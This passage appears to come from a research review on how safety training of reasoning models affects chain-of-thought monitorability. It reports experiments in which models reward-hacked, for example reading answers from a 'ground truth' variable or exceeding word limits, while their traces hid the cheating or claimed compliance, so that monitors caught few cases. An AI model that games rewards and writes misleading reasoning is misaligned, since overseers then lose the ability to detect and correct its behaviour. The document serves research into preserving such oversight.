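SARA's rewards conflict less than those in OpenAI's experiment. In that experiment, the coding agent could still get reward by cheating, so training favoured cheating without mentioning it. Under SARA, a harmful answer loses reward, and both parts of the formula favour refusal. The rewards conflict again when the guard model misclassifies a harmful answer as safe, because the highest-reward response could then be an early promise to refuse followed by harmful help.

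A test by Zhou and colleagues shows that models can recognise harm about equally often yet differ in how often they answer unsafely. They trained a version of the 8B model using only the reward for early recognition of harm. On SafeChain, 71.4% of its traces recognised the harm, compared with 71.0% of RECAP's, but 12.6% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 1.2% of RECAP's. SARA's answer reward corrects most of this difference, though Zhou and colleagues do not report whether a monitor could still predict the model's behaviour from its traces.

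SEAR creates the opposite problem because its traces contain harmful plans that the model does not carry out. A monitor looking for harmful intentions would therefore raise many false alarms, and an operator who learned to ignore them might also ignore a real one.

Leaving the trace out of the reward, as RECAP and Self-ReSET do, does not fully protect it from the reward's influence. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025) describes a small experiment that penalised Qwen3-4B for using the phrase "ground truth" in its visible output. The phrase almost disappeared from the trace too, though the model still solved the task by reading the correct answer from a variable with that name.

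They suggest two causes. A model that learns to produce safe-looking output may generalise the habit to everything it writes. Safe-looking reasoning may also make safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces both. Rohin Shah commented that the task was artificial, that the model could succeed only by cheating, and that the cheating needed little reasoning. The follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, reports two remedies that improved both monitoring and task performance compared with ordinary training.

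Errors in the reward can have a similar effect. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave three models rewards that contradicted their instructions. For example, they asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the permitted length while their traces still discussed keeping to the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward. Guard models also make mistakes, so safety training that rewards only answers could produce misleading traces in the same way.

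The amount of pressure matters as well. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let some grading models see the traces while training several released models, contrary to its own policy. It found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise raise. But the review points out that training could have suppressed something rare and important, such as an occasional mention of a misaligned goal, without changing the overall scores. It adds that Anthropic had exposed traces to graders in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

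Monitoring can also get harder for a developer that tries to protect it. The model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Training may be able to reward reasoning for being informative instead of looking safe. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the faulty reward favoured and added that description to the training prompts. The trained model then discussed the real incentive more openly in its traces, and monitoring improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding traces for how much information they share with the output.

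*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a more direct reward. The researchers add a cue to the prompt that may sway the model towards a particular answer, and one judge checks whether the model gave that answer. A second judge sees only the trace and checks whether it cites the cue and commits to that answer. The model earns 4 points if both checks pass, loses 2 if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. Applied to safety, a reward like this would penalise a model for planning to refuse in its trace and then giving a harmful answer, and also for planning to help and then refusing. The second penalty would rule out SEAR's approach, but a model could still make a mistake in its reasoning and correct it, provided the correction appears in the trace.
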